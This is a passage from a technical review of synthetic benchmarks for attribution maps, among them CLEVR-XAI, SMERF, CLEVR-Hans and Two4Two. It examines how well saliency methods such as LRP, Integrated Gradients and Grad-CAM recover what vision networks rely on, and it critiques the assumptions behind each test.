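The network's confidence has a smaller effect. Restricting the test to answers to which the network assigned a probability above 0.99999 raises LRP's mass accuracy from 0.85 to 0.90 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.71 to 0.75. Arras and colleagues suggest that when the network is less confident, it may be using several objects, in which case a correct map would also be spread out. If so, even a perfect method would score below 1, and part of the error that the test attributes to the method comes from the network.

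### The clash with earlier tests

Two earlier tests gave results nearly opposite to CLEVR-XAI's. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, or retrained it on shuffled labels, and checked whether the attribution maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, while Gradient and Grad-CAM passed. In the remove-and-retrain test of Hooker and colleagues, Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did about as well as a random ranking of the pixels, or worse.

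The randomization test checks whether an attribution map changes when the network's weights are randomized. If the map looks the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that produces such maps is unsuitable for debugging a network or explaining the relationship it has learned between inputs and outputs. Hooker and colleagues retrain the network after deleting pixels to avoid the distribution shift that the deletion causes.

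Arras and colleagues reply that both tests examine something other than the network in use. The randomization test changes the network's weights, and the other test changes the pictures and trains a new network. They suspect that these changes introduce artefacts and make the tests too crude for ranking methods. CLEVR-XAI changes neither the network nor the pictures but, unlike the randomization test, it requires an assumption about which object the network used.

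The Relation Network's structure helps to narrow the disagreement, because the question enters only after the convolutional layers. If Guided Backpropagation's map did not depend on anything above those layers, it would be the same for every question about a picture, and the method could not put four fifths of its score for objects on the right one. Arras and colleagues use a similar argument against *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020), which found that several methods, including LRP and Guided Backpropagation, are independent of the higher layers' weights. They accept that this may hold for very deep networks, but did not see it harm the maps in their 12-layer network.

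The randomization test could still be right, because a method may find the right object and yet be insensitive to much of what the network computed about it. Pahde and colleagues compared each map for the network's answer with a map for another, randomly chosen answer. For LRP and Excitation Backprop on CLEVR-XAI, the similarity was between 0.98 and 1.00, where lower is better. Some of this may be due to the large empty areas the maps share. But CLEVR-XAI could not detect the problem, because the right object is the same whether the answer is "metal" or "rubber". The maps show which areas of the image the network used, but may show very little about why it chose one answer over the other.

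Pahde and colleagues draw a different lesson from similar results on photographs. When a map becomes more focused on the main object, the maps for different classes become more alike and the randomization score gets worse, so they advise caution with such scores. Both readings are reasonable, but for different uses. A map that is the same for every answer can be enough for a user who wants to know which object mattered, but not for one who wants to know why the network output "metal".

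### What the ranking assumes

Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the simple questions and then reported that same score, without a separate test set. With nearly 40,000 questions, this probably inflated the scores very little. They kept the same settings for the complex questions, and the order largely held, but those questions use the same pictures and network. A bigger problem is that a user with an ordinary network has no masks for choosing a baseline or a noise level. The ranking compares methods at their best settings, and Arras and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal method would need no such tuning.

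Samek is also one of the inventors of LRP, the method that ranked first, and in the BIFOLD article he says the team was "extremely happy" with its result. This isn't evidence of a mistake, but the study involved many choices, including the network, the masks and the settings to try, so a repetition by an unconnected group would be valuable. Pahde and colleagues obtained a similar mass accuracy for LRP on simple questions, 0.83, but Samek is a co-author there too. Repeating the study is also harder than it should be. Arras, Osman and Samek provide the dataset and the code for scoring maps in the project's public repository, *CLEVR-XAI*, but in a 2024 copy they still only promise the code that produced the maps.

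Shadows are a smaller problem. The masks exclude them, so a map loses points for marking a shadow even if the network used it. Arras and colleagues accepted this because they wanted realistic lighting. They also argue that objects in these crowded scenes often overlap, which makes it harder for a network to rely on the area around an object.

The most important assumption is that a network that answers correctly has used the target. To test this, Arras and colleagues repeated the comparison with colour questions only, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself, whereas its shape might be guessed from its shadow. If the network had often relied on other regions for the remaining questions, the scores for colour questions should have been clearly higher, but they were not. LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.87, and that of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.70.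 Guided Backpropagation gained the most among the better methods, from 0.58 to 0.64.

For colour questions, this is a good argument that the target contributed to the answer, apart from lucky guesses and scenes where another object has the same colour. It does not show that the network used only the target, or all of it. Extending the argument to other questions makes it weaker, because that step relies on the methods being tested. A method that always marked the object named in the question would score equally well on every type of question, whatever the network had used. The yellow ball is some evidence against this, since the maps there did not mark the object in the question. But Arras and colleagues selected that example from the network's most confident errors, and a few such cases cannot show how the methods behave in general.

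### Newer methods and transformers

*AGOP as Explanation* scored newer methods on CLEVR-XAI pictures in 2026, using its altered task of naming the material that dominates a scene. The methods start from the squared gradient at each pixel position, averaged over the training pictures. AGOP-Global uses this average as the map for every picture, and AGOP-Weighted multiplies the picture's own gradient by the square root of the average. The network was a ResNet-18, a common convolutional classifier. The intersection over union between the maps and the All Objects mask was as follows:

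| Method | Intersection over union |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.179 |
| AGOP-Global | 0.149 |
| Random map | 0.130 |
| AGOP-Weighted | 0.129 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.109 |

*AGOP as Explanation* reports gains of 37% and 18% over Integrated Gradients for the two new methods. But AGOP-Weighted is no better than a random map, and Integrated Gradients used the black baseline that had already done badly on CLEVR-XAI. The share of the score that fell on objects was between 0.149 and 0.169 for every method, compared with 0.154 for random maps. Such small differences are weak evidence of which method is better. The results confirm the problem with Grad-CAM's grid, which had only 2 by 2 cells here. The highest point of Grad-CAM's map fell on an object in 0.2% of the pictures, although objects covered about 16% of the area.

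All these results come from convolutional networks, but many current vision systems are transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across all of them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared attribution methods on both kinds of network and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers. The ranking that Arras and colleagues found for one small Relation Network is therefore weak evidence of how the methods would rank on a transformer.

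Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, did test transformers, but on their own scenes of flat shapes in a grid. They object that CLEVR-XAI cannot be used to determine whether a network reasoned about a scene or took a shortcut. They therefore trained two copies of a transformer called MDETR on questions such as how many red squares are left of a blue circle. The first copy was trained on scenes with extra red squares that were not left of the circle, so it had to use the circle. The second was trained on scenes in which every red square was left of the circle, so it could simply count them all. The second copy answered every question correctly on scenes like those it was trained on. On scenes like the first copy's, it answered only 49% correctly, and only 8% when the question named two reference objects.

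Belsare and colleagues then computed maps for both copies. With the MultiViz method, mass accuracy was about 0.44 for each. With MultiSHAP, it was 0.616 for the copy that had to use the circle and 0.689 for the one that had learned the shortcut. The main evaluation used different scenes for the two copies, which alone could change the scores. Still, a user who took a higher MultiSHAP mass accuracy as a sign of sound reasoning would have preferred the copy that ignored the circle.

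## SMERF: seven label rules checked in the trained network

CLEVR-XAI assumes that a network has used the object in the question if it answers correctly. In 2021, Kim and colleagues tried to replace such assumptions with a test. Their framework, SMERF (Simulated ModEl Reasoning Evaluation Framework), trains a network on a known rule, checks that the network follows it, and only then scores the network's attribution maps.

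Kim and colleagues also wanted to know how the maps behave when an output depends on several objects together. Earlier tests with a known answer had used one relevant region, such as the background behind an object. At about the same time, Zhou, Booth and colleagues modified datasets to create known attributions in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* Kim and colleagues point out that this work concerned reliance on a single artificial feature. A network trained on photographs may follow a more complicated rule. In the baseball example, it might use the glove when a hitter is in the picture and the bat when there isn't one.

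### Letters and boxes

The SMERF images, called TextBox, are much plainer than CLEVR's, with no 3D scene, lighting or shadows. A program places flat white shapes at random, without overlap, on a black square of 64 by 64 pixels. An image can contain a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter stands for the bat, the large box for the glove and the small box for the hitter.

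Apart from position, the contents of an image vary in three ways. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each of the two boxes can be present or missing, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. A bucket is the set of all images with the same combination.

A label rule gives each bucket the label 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues treat the letter as the feature a network ought to use and the boxes as accidental ones, and they group their seven rules by how much the label depends on the boxes:

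| Reliance on the boxes | Rule | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Simple-NR | 0 for A, 1 for B |
| Full | Simple-FR | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Full | Complex-FR | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional | Complex-CR1 | With the small box: 1 if the large box is also present, otherwise 0. Without it: 0 for A, 1 for B |
| Conditional | Complex-CR2 | With the large box: 1 if the small box is also present, otherwise 0. Without it: 0 for A, 1 for B |
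| Conditional | Complex-CR3 | With the small box: 0 for A, 1 for B. Without it: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional | Complex-CR4 | With the large box: 0 for A, 1 for B. Without it: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0 |

A simple rule depends on one object and a complex rule on more than one. The four conditional rules share a structure, in which one box determines what the label depends on. For Complex-CR1, let $s$ and $l$ be 1 if the small and large boxes are present and 0 if they are missing, and let $t$ be 0 for A and 1 for B. The label is then

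$$y = s\,l + (1-s)\,t$$

Some rules do not label every bucket. Simple-NR has no label for images without a letter, so it covers only 8 of the 12 buckets, and each conditional rule covers 10. Kim and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network for each rule, with 2,000 images per bucket for the simple rules and 15,000 for the conditional ones. For Complex-FR, they used 2,000 images from each of the nine buckets labelled 0 and 6,000 from each of the three labelled 1 to make both labels equally common.

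### Complex-CR1, bucket by bucket

For every labelled bucket, Kim and colleagues list the objects that a correct map should highlight and those it should not highlight. The table gives their lists for Complex-CR1. The last column, derived from the rule, shows which single changes to the image would flip the label, ignoring changes that lead to an unlabelled bucket.

| Bucket | Contents | Label | Focus on | Avoid | Changes that flip the label |
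|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | none | | | |
| 2 | A | 0 | letter | nothing | swap A for B |
| 3 | B | 1 | letter | nothing | swap B for A; add small box |
| 4 | small box | 0 | small box | nothing | add large box |
| 5 | small box, A | 0 | small box | letter | add large box |
| 6 | small box, B | 0 | small box | letter | add large box; remove small box |
| 7 | large box | none | | | |
| 8 | large box, A | 0 | letter | large box | swap A for B; add small box |
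| 9 | large box, B | 1 | letter | large box | swap B for A |
| 10 | both boxes | 1 | both boxes | nothing | remove large box |
| 11 | both boxes, A | 1 | both boxes | letter | remove either box |
| 12 | both boxes, B | 1 | both boxes | letter | remove large box |

The focus lists follow the rule as written. If the small box is present, the label then depends on the large box and not on the letter, so the map should mark whichever boxes are visible. If the small box is missing, the letter determines the label and the large box is irrelevant.

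The last column doesn't always agree with the lists. In bucket 5, the map should focus on the small box, but removing that box leads to bucket 2, which has the same label. The same happens in bucket 12, where removing the small box leads to bucket 9.

### The bucket check

After training the network, Kim and colleagues measure its accuracy on new images from every labelled bucket. Because many buckets differ by a single object, these accuracies show which objects the output depends on. Suppose a network trained on Complex-CR1 ignored the large box. It could not tell bucket 6 from bucket 12, which differ only in that box and have different labels, so its accuracies on the two would add up to about 100%. A network that follows the rule scores nearly 100% on each.

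In the same way, buckets 2 and 3 test whether the network uses the letter when both boxes are missing, and buckets 3 and 6 test whether it uses the small box. Buckets 10, 11 and 12 test whether the network ignores the letter when both boxes are present. All three have the label 1, so high accuracy on all of them shows that the letter rarely changes the network's answer.

This is stronger evidence than CLEVR-XAI has for its masks, and many newer test sets still lack it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), for example, places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats it as a reasonable assumption that the network's decision regions match the mask.

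The networks for the simple rules reached an accuracy of 1.00 in every bucket. Those for the complex rules were slightly less accurate. The lowest accuracy was 0.90, on Complex-CR3 images with both boxes and a B, although that network averaged 98.8% over its ten buckets. Complex-CR2 had a bucket at 0.91, and Complex-CR4 had one at 0.92. In about one in ten images from these buckets, the network did not follow the rule, so the focus list may not describe what it used.

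### What the check can miss

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt about what the network relies on, partly because of the unlabelled buckets. Under Simple-NR, every training image contains a letter, so a network could be right in all eight buckets by detecting only B and outputting 0 for everything else. An A would then have no influence, since the output would be 0 without it, but the focus list still requires the map to mark the A. The version of an8Flower with balls and thorns had the same weakness. Recording the output for images without a letter would help show whether the network detects only B, although it never trained on such images.

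A second gap is that the check measures accuracy, which shows only whether the right label has the higher score, while attribution methods explain the score itself. Suppose the score for label 1 is 8 in an image with both boxes and 5 after someone adds an A, and label 1 has the higher score both times. The network passes the check even though the letter lowered the score by 3. A map that marks the letter would be correct, yet SMERF would count it as an error. Comparing average scores between buckets would reveal such effects, but Kim and colleagues report only accuracies.

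A network can also get the right labels without following the written rule. If $l = t$, the formula for Complex-CR1 gives $y = t$ whatever $s$ is, so an image with the large box and a B has the label 1 with or without the small box. In bucket 12, a network could get the right answer from the two boxes or from the large box and the letter. Under the focus list, using the two boxes is correct and the letter is an object to avoid. CLEVR-XAI's Union mask has a similar problem because it depends on the order of a program's filters.

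Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) study this kind of redundancy in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, using data built from logical rules. They distinguish between the smallest sets of inputs that are enough to derive a class and the full set of inputs that carry relevant information. Bucket 12 has two smallest sets of two objects each, and its full set contains all three objects. A map that marks all three is wrong according to the focus list but right if the aim is to show all the relevant information.

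They also emphasise that combining interactions into one score per input loses information, and the conditional rules contain many interactions. Under Complex-CR1, adding the small box changes the label from 0 to 1 in an image with a large box and an A, but from 1 to 0 in an image with only a B. A single score for the small box can't describe both effects.

Some researchers set a network's weights by hand because they consider training the wrong way to obtain a network with known reasoning. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that a trained network isn't guaranteed to use all the designed features and no others. *XAI-Units* (2025) cites the Rashomon effect, in which quite different models fit the same data equally well. The bucket check rules out many of these alternative models because they give different labels in at least one labelled bucket, but it cannot distinguish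 between models that agree in all of them.

### Primary and secondary focus

Kim and colleagues score a map by its Attribution Focus Level (AFL), the same quantity as mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI. Primary AFL (PAFL) is the share of the map's total attribution that falls on the objects to focus on, and secondary AFL (SAFL) is the share that falls on the objects to avoid. Attribution on the background counts towards neither, so the two add up to at most 1.

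A map succeeds if PAFL is above 0.5, meaning that more than half of its score lies on the right objects. It fails if SAFL is above PAFL. A map can also do neither. Take an invented Simple-FR image that contains the large box, the small box and a letter of 80 pixels. Only the large box is relevant. Suppose the map gives these scores:

| Region | Pixels | Score per pixel | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
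| Large box | 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.42 |
| Small box | 16 | 5 | 80 | 0.08 |
| Letter | 80 | 1 | 80 | 0.08 |
| Background | 3,900 | 0.1 | 390 | 0.41 |

PAFL is 0.42, too low for success, and SAFL is 0.17, too low for failure. The map gives the highest total score to the correct object, the large box, and each pixel of the box scores 40 times as much as a background pixel. But the background is so large that its weak scores add up to nearly as much as the box's.

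The same map gets a different result under intersection over union, which compares the relevant object with an equal number of top-scoring pixels, here 100. Without the blurring that Kim and colleagues apply first, these would be the 16 pixels of the small box and 84 from the large one, giving 84/116 = 0.72, well above their threshold of 0.5 for that measure. They report both measures but prefer AFL because thresholding can hide a strong score on the wrong object. In their example, the pixels of a relevant object score 1 and those of an irrelevant object score 0.8. The irrelevant object has a SAFL of 0.24, but its intersection over union is 0 because none of its pixels is among the top ones.

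However, object size affects AFL. The small box has 16 pixels and the large one 100. If a map gave every white pixel the same score, the small box would have a low share in any image that also contained a letter. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared the average score per pixel. In some buckets of the complex rules, that average was much higher on the irrelevant objects than on the relevant ones, so size alone does not explain the failures.

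### Results for the simple rules

Kim and colleagues tested 15 methods, counting four versions of LRP and two of DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the difference back to the pixels. The other methods new to this report are Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient; Deep Taylor Decomposition, a relative of LRP; and DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values. Unlike Arras and colleagues in their work on CLEVR-XAI, Kim and colleagues did not search for the best settings of each method.

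With the two simple rules, most methods had an average PAFL above 0.5 and a lower SAFL, but Gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation did not. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method to succeed, under both rules, in every bucket that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects.

The black background probably accounts for part of this ranking. A black pixel has the value 0, so Input×Gradient gives it an attribution of 0 regardless of how the network uses it. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and the basic LRP rule do the same. The four weak methods don't multiply by the pixel's value, so they can assign some of their attribution to the background. Integrated Gradients had a similar advantage in CLEVR-XAI when its baseline matched the grey floor. Scores fell when Kim and colleagues replaced SMERF's black background with random noise or photographs.

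Grad-CAM did much better in SMERF than in CLEVR-XAI, where its grid cells were larger than the average small target. The network for SMERF's simple rules has three convolutional layers that each halve the width and height of their input, so the final grid has about 8 by 8 cells. Each cell covers roughly 64 pixels of the image, less than the area of the large box.

The maps were worse when images contained irrelevant objects. For every method, PAFL was lower in buckets with an irrelevant object than in otherwise similar buckets without it, even though the rule was the same. With Simple-FR, almost all methods had their lowest PAFL in images that contained every object. Kim and colleagues describe this as attribution shifting from the relevant object to the irrelevant ones.

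Some decline is almost inevitable, because any score on the new object reduces the share of the others. But a map that reflected the rule would give the new object no score. The networks had an accuracy of 1.00 in all these buckets, so the extra objects did not change their answers, though they may have slightly changed the scores behind those answers, which accuracy does not measure.

### Results for the complex rules

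Every method's PAFL fell with the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT averaged just above 0.5, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP dropped further. SAFL rose and came close to 0.5 for some methods. Every method's average intersection over union was below 0.5.

The averages hide large differences between buckets. With Complex-CR2, the letter decides the label in a bucket that contained the small box but not the large one, and most methods succeeded there. All of them clearly failed in a bucket with only the large box and in one with both boxes. For the complex rules in general, the poster by Kim and colleagues reports that almost all methods failed on more than half of the images.

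Kim and colleagues counted successes only in buckets with both relevant and irrelevant objects, since a map cannot mark the wrong object if there is none. Only one method, a version of LRP, succeeded in all such buckets of a complex rule, and it did so only for Complex-FR. That result is less impressive because Complex-FR has only two qualifying buckets, those with both boxes and a letter, while Complex-CR1 has six. The other Complex-FR images with a letter have the label 0 and no object to focus on.

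A user cannot tell from the maps which rule a network follows. Kim and colleagues show Integrated Gradients maps of the same four images for networks trained on different rules, and almost every map highlights every object. In one image the large box looks most important even for the Simple-NR network, whose label never depends on a box. In their conference slides, they show maps from four networks and ask whether any relies only on the text. Two of them do, but it is hard to tell from the maps.

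Attribution maps are meant to explain individual outputs, but here they mostly show where the objects are. Averaging the maps over whole buckets of images might distinguish the rules better than a single map does.

### Other networks

The comparison between simple and complex rules may be flawed because the networks also differ. The small network used for the simple rules could not learn the complex ones well enough, so Kim and colleagues used a larger network for those, with an extra convolutional layer, an extra fully connected layer and more filters. The lower scores on the complex rules might have come from the larger network instead of the rules themselves.

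The researchers repeated the experiments with AlexNet and VGG16, two much larger networks once standard for photographs. They left out DeepLIFT because its software did not support one of the layers. For all the methods tested, average and worst-case scores were again lower on the complex rules than on the simple ones. The drop is therefore unlikely to come from the particular small networks, although the experiments covered only convolutional networks, not transformers.

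Kim and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the training images contain small alterations designed to make the network fail. Earlier research had suggested that the gradients of such networks are better at ignoring irrelevant objects. SMERF partly confirmed this. Gradient and SmoothGrad scored higher on these networks than on ordinary ones when the rule was simple, but all methods still scored lower on complex rules than on simple ones.

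### When the label depends on a missing object

Several of the rules depend on what is missing from the image, but a map can only mark what is there. Under Simple-FR, an image without the large box has the label 0 because the box is missing, and no region of the image corresponds to that reason. A method might therefore score low because no map could show the reason for the label, rather than because the method is poor.

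Kim and colleagues avoid the most obvious form of this problem by not computing PAFL for images that have no object to focus on. This excludes six of the twelve buckets in Simple-FR and nine of the twelve in Complex-FR.

Other buckets combine a visible object with a missing one, and these do count. In five of the ten labelled buckets of Complex-CR1, adding a missing box would flip the label. In bucket 5, which contains the small box and an A, adding a missing box is the only single change that would flip it. The map must still put more than half of its score on the small box to succeed.

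The worst result for Complex-CR2 comes from a bucket of this kind. Its images contain the large box and a B, and their label is 0 because the small box is missing. The focus list includes only the large box. Thirteen of the 15 methods had their lowest PAFL here, and most put more of their score on the letter than on the box.

Marking the large box is a reasonable demand in this case, because removing it would leave the letter to decide the label, which would become 1. It is less clear that the letter deserves no score at all. A Shapley calculation that starts from an empty image and adds the two objects in either order gives one answer. Treat the network's output as equal to the label, and let $u$ be its output for the empty image, which this rule leaves unlabelled:

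| Order | Effect of the letter | Effect of the large box |
|---|---|---|
| Letter first | from $u$ to 1 | from 1 to 0 |
| Large box first | from 0 to 0 | from $u$ to 0 |
| Average change | $(1-u)/2$ | $-(1+u)/2$ |

Ignoring signs, the two averages add up to 1, and the box's share is $(1+u)/2$. If $u$ lies between 0 and 1, the box gets at least half. The letter can therefore correctly receive up to half of the score, so SMERF is too strict when it treats any score on the letter as misplaced. But the letter's correct share is never larger than the box's, so this calculation does not justify the maps that scored the letter higher.

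Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *What is Missing?*, which examines how networks respond to absence. They trained a tiny network to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" received positive input from the red and blue pixels and negative input from green. Integrated Gradients marked the red and blue pixels for this output but did not show that the missing green pixel mattered.

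Something similar may happen with Complex-CR2. A network could compute its score for label 0 from whatever is visible, including the letter, and cancel that score when the small box appears. A map that marked the letter would then correctly describe the network's computation but would count as a failure under SMERF. The bucket check cannot rule this out because it tests only the labels.

Hesse and colleagues present evidence that larger networks also use the absence of features. For each channel in VGG19's last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch into a corner of each. The average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with the patch that activated the channel least. The small drop for random patches suggests that covering part of the image explains little of the larger drop.

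As a remedy, they propose computing a label's map on images that belong to other labels. In the green-pixel test, they took an image that contained a green pixel and attributed the output for "no green pixel". The green pixel then received a negative score. The equivalent for Complex-CR2 would be to attribute the output for label 0 in an image with both boxes, where the small box should receive a negative score. SMERF scores one map per image against that image's own focus list, so information that appears only across several images doesn't count toward the score.

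The objection does not cover all the failures. With Complex-CR2, every method also failed in a bucket with both boxes, where all the objects that determine the label are visible. The decline under simple rules when irrelevant objects appear is also unrelated to absence. These results are the stronger evidence against the methods, although they still depend on the assumption that an object that leaves the label unchanged also leaves the network's score unchanged. Researchers could easily test this by drawing the same image with and without the letter and comparing the two scores.

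## Rules about colour, shape and size: CLEVR-Hans, Two4Two and FunnyNodules

SMERF's rules mostly concern which objects are in the image, but many label rules concern an object's attributes, such as its colour or shape. If the only large object in a scene is a red cube, the questions "What colour is the large object?" and "What shape is the large object?" have the same ground-truth mask, the outline of the cube. An attribution map that marks the cube exactly gets a full score on either question, but it doesn't show whether the network used the colour or the shape.

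A network finds the edges of the cube by comparing the colour values on either side of them, so the same values encode both the cube's shape and its colour. Keeping the scores for the three colour channels separate therefore does not show which of the two the network used.

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, illustrate the problem with coloured handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training images, but in the test images the colours no longer matched the digits. A small convolutional network scored 100% on the training images and 23% on the test images, so it had mostly learned the colours. It classified one test image, a zero in the colour of the training nines, as a nine. The Grad-CAM map correctly marked the digit but did not show that colour had caused the error.

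Some newer methods add words to the map. *TextCAM* (2025) tests one on CLEVR scenes with red and blue cubes and balls, using two classifiers on top of the same image network, one for shape and one for colour. All four combinations are equally common, so neither classifier can predict its label from the other's attribute. On 100 new images per classifier, the method always produced the correct shape word for the shape classifier and the correct colour word for the colour classifier. This is an easy test, with only two shapes and two colours, but the words could not have been scored with a mask.

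### CLEVR-Hans: a colour that predicts the class only in training

Stammer and colleagues used the CLEVR generator to build CLEVR-Hans, a classification set in which some classes have a confounder, an attribute that predicts the class in the training images but not in the test images. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

| Class | Label rule | Training and validation images | Test images |
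|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always grey | the large cube has a random colour |
| 2 | a small sphere and a small metal cube | the small sphere is always metal | the small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | no confounder | no confounder |

Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. No image satisfies more than one complete rule, although an image may satisfy part of another class's rule. In training, "a large grey cube and a large cylinder" fits class 1 just as well as the real rule.

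Stammer and colleagues trained a shortened ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, five times from different starting weights. Its mean accuracy was 99.55% on the validation images, which contain the confounders, and 70.34% on the test images. Most of the errors came from the grey cube in class 1. CLEVR has eight colours, so about one large cube in eight is still grey in the test images. A network that recognised class 1 only when the cube was grey, and made no other mistakes, would score (⅛ + 1 + 1)/3, or about 71%, which is close to the measured 70.34%.

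The metal sphere in class 2 caused the network little difficulty. The designers planted both confounders in the same way, but the network seems to have relied on only one. A test that required every explanation of class 2 to include the metal sphere would therefore be wrong for this network.

The larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes, including some with rules about position and number. Images in one class, for example, contain a small cyan object in front of two red ones, and in training the cyan object is always a cube. Accuracy fell less here, from 96.09% to 84.50%. Stammer and colleagues suggest that with more classes, more large grey cubes appear in images outside class 1, which makes grey a less useful cue. How strongly a network uses a confounder thus depends partly on the rest of the dataset.

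A fall in accuracy could also mean that the rules are hard to learn from new scenes. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) uses a version of CLEVR-Hans3 that helps to check this. It has the same rules but no confounders, so the training, validation and test images all follow the same distribution.

### What the maps showed

Stammer and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for the network and found them too unspecific to show whether it had learned that class 1 needs two objects. Grad-CAM is known to produce coarse maps, and the researchers had removed the network's last six convolutional layers to get a finer grid.

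In a second experiment, Stammer and colleagues penalised the network during training whenever its Grad-CAM map strayed from the relevant objects. The new maps marked those objects clearly, but the network still relied on grey, and its test accuracy was 70.77%, almost the same as before. Checking only the location marked by the maps would not have exposed this confounder.

The evidence on maps comes from one attribution method and a handful of example pictures. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this evidence, because a cube and its grey colour cover the same pixels, so no method that returns only a location can separate them.

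### Attribution over a table of attributes

Researchers can also use CLEVR-Hans to evaluate explanations that list attributes object by object. Stammer and colleagues used a two-part network to produce such explanations. The first part, trained on ordinary CLEVR scenes, turns the picture into a table with one row per object and columns for position and for each possible shape, size, colour and material. The second part predicts the class from this table alone. Integrated Gradients, with a table of zeros as its baseline, then scores each entry. The attribution method is the same as for pixels, but "grey" and "cube" are separate inputs, so they can receive separate scores.

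This network also relied on the confounders. Its accuracy was 98.55% on the validation images but 81.71% on the test images, and only 53% on the class 1 test images. Its explanations revealed this reliance. *Learning by Self-Explaining* (2023) shows explanations from the same kind of network for four randomly chosen training images from class 1, in which the grey of the large cubes gets a high score.

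Stammer and colleagues scored such explanations against an answer key with 1 for every attribute in the class rule and 0 for everything else. The error was the sum of the absolute differences between the key and the explanation. Its mean was 4.99 over all test images and 6.57 for class 1, the highest of the three classes.

That error measures how far a network departs from the label rule, as Stammer and colleagues intended. It would be misleading as a test of attribution methods. Suppose a network relies on a grey cube of any size and a large cylinder. A faithful explanation gives 1 to "grey" and 0 to the cube's "large", which differs from the key in two places, so its error is 2. An explanation that copied the class rule would have an error of 0, although it would hide the confounder. To test the attribution method, the key has to describe what the model relies on, which has to be measured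 separately.

Explanations of this kind also assume that the column headed "grey" responds to grey objects. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) warns that this assumption can fail when training never shows certain combinations of shape and colour. A model may then mistake blue cones for red pyramids and vice versa, so an explanation that names the cone's colour would be false. The risk is smaller in CLEVR-Hans, where the first part of the network learned from labelled attributes.

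### Two4Two: measuring reliance on each attribute

Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) designed the Two4Two generator for experiments with people. They chose invented animals so that participants would bring no prior knowledge to the task. Each animal consists of eight blocks rendered in Blender, with four in a row for the spine and two pairs for the legs. One pair of legs is shifted inward along the spine in the class called Peeky, and outward in the class called Stretchy.

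The designers can set each of the other attributes on a continuous scale. The colours of the animal and the background each range from red to blue, and the blocks range from cubes to spheres. The animal can also bend, rotate in three directions and move around the picture. Colour and block shape occupy the same pixels, so an attribution map can't separate them. Leg position is also hard to mark because it is a relation between the legs and the spine.

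Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, planted two biases in their dataset. Leg position runs from 0 to 1, and between 0.48 and 0.52 it gives no information because the two classes are equally likely. In that range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so learning colour could improve the network's predictions. Away from the range, the colours gradually became evenly mixed. Block shape was random within the range, but clear Peekies were mostly cubic and clear Stretchies mostly round, so shape added nothing to what the legs already showed.

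After training the network, Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute of the animal at a time, rendered it again and compared the network's outputs. The network outputs a single number, the logit, whose sign decides the class. The table gives the share of predictions that switched class, the median size of the change in the logit, and $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in the logit changes explained by a linear fit to the attribute change.

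| Attribute | Predictions that switched | Median logit change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

The network used both planted biases, and it relied on colour more than shape. But the values in the first two columns barely distinguish block shape from attributes that had no link to the class. Turning the animal moved the logit more than changing the shape of its blocks did. Only $R^2$ clearly distinguishes shape from these attributes, because changing cubes to spheres tends to push the output in one direction, while turning the animal or changing the background can push it in either direction.

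A near-zero $R^2$ does not rule out a systematic effect of rotation. The yaw angle covers a full circle, so an effect that rose over the first half and fell over the second would still give a value near zero. The measurement is therefore stronger evidence of no steady trend with rotation than of no reliance on it.

### Do explanations help people find the bias?

Because Sixt and colleagues had measured what the network relied on, they could test whether explanations help people discover it. As a baseline, they used a grid of 50 images sorted into five columns by the network's output, from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy. People who saw only this grid could look for attributes that changed from column to column.

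A small trial by Schuessler and colleagues, with 30 participants and different biases, had suggested that the grid could be improved. While 83% of participants recognised that the legs mattered, only 43% found a colour bias and 47% a rotation bias. In a first study by Sixt and colleagues, with 50 participants, 86% of those kept in the analysis identified the legs and 49% the colour.

The main study had 240 participants, 80 in each of three conditions. The first group saw the sorted grid.

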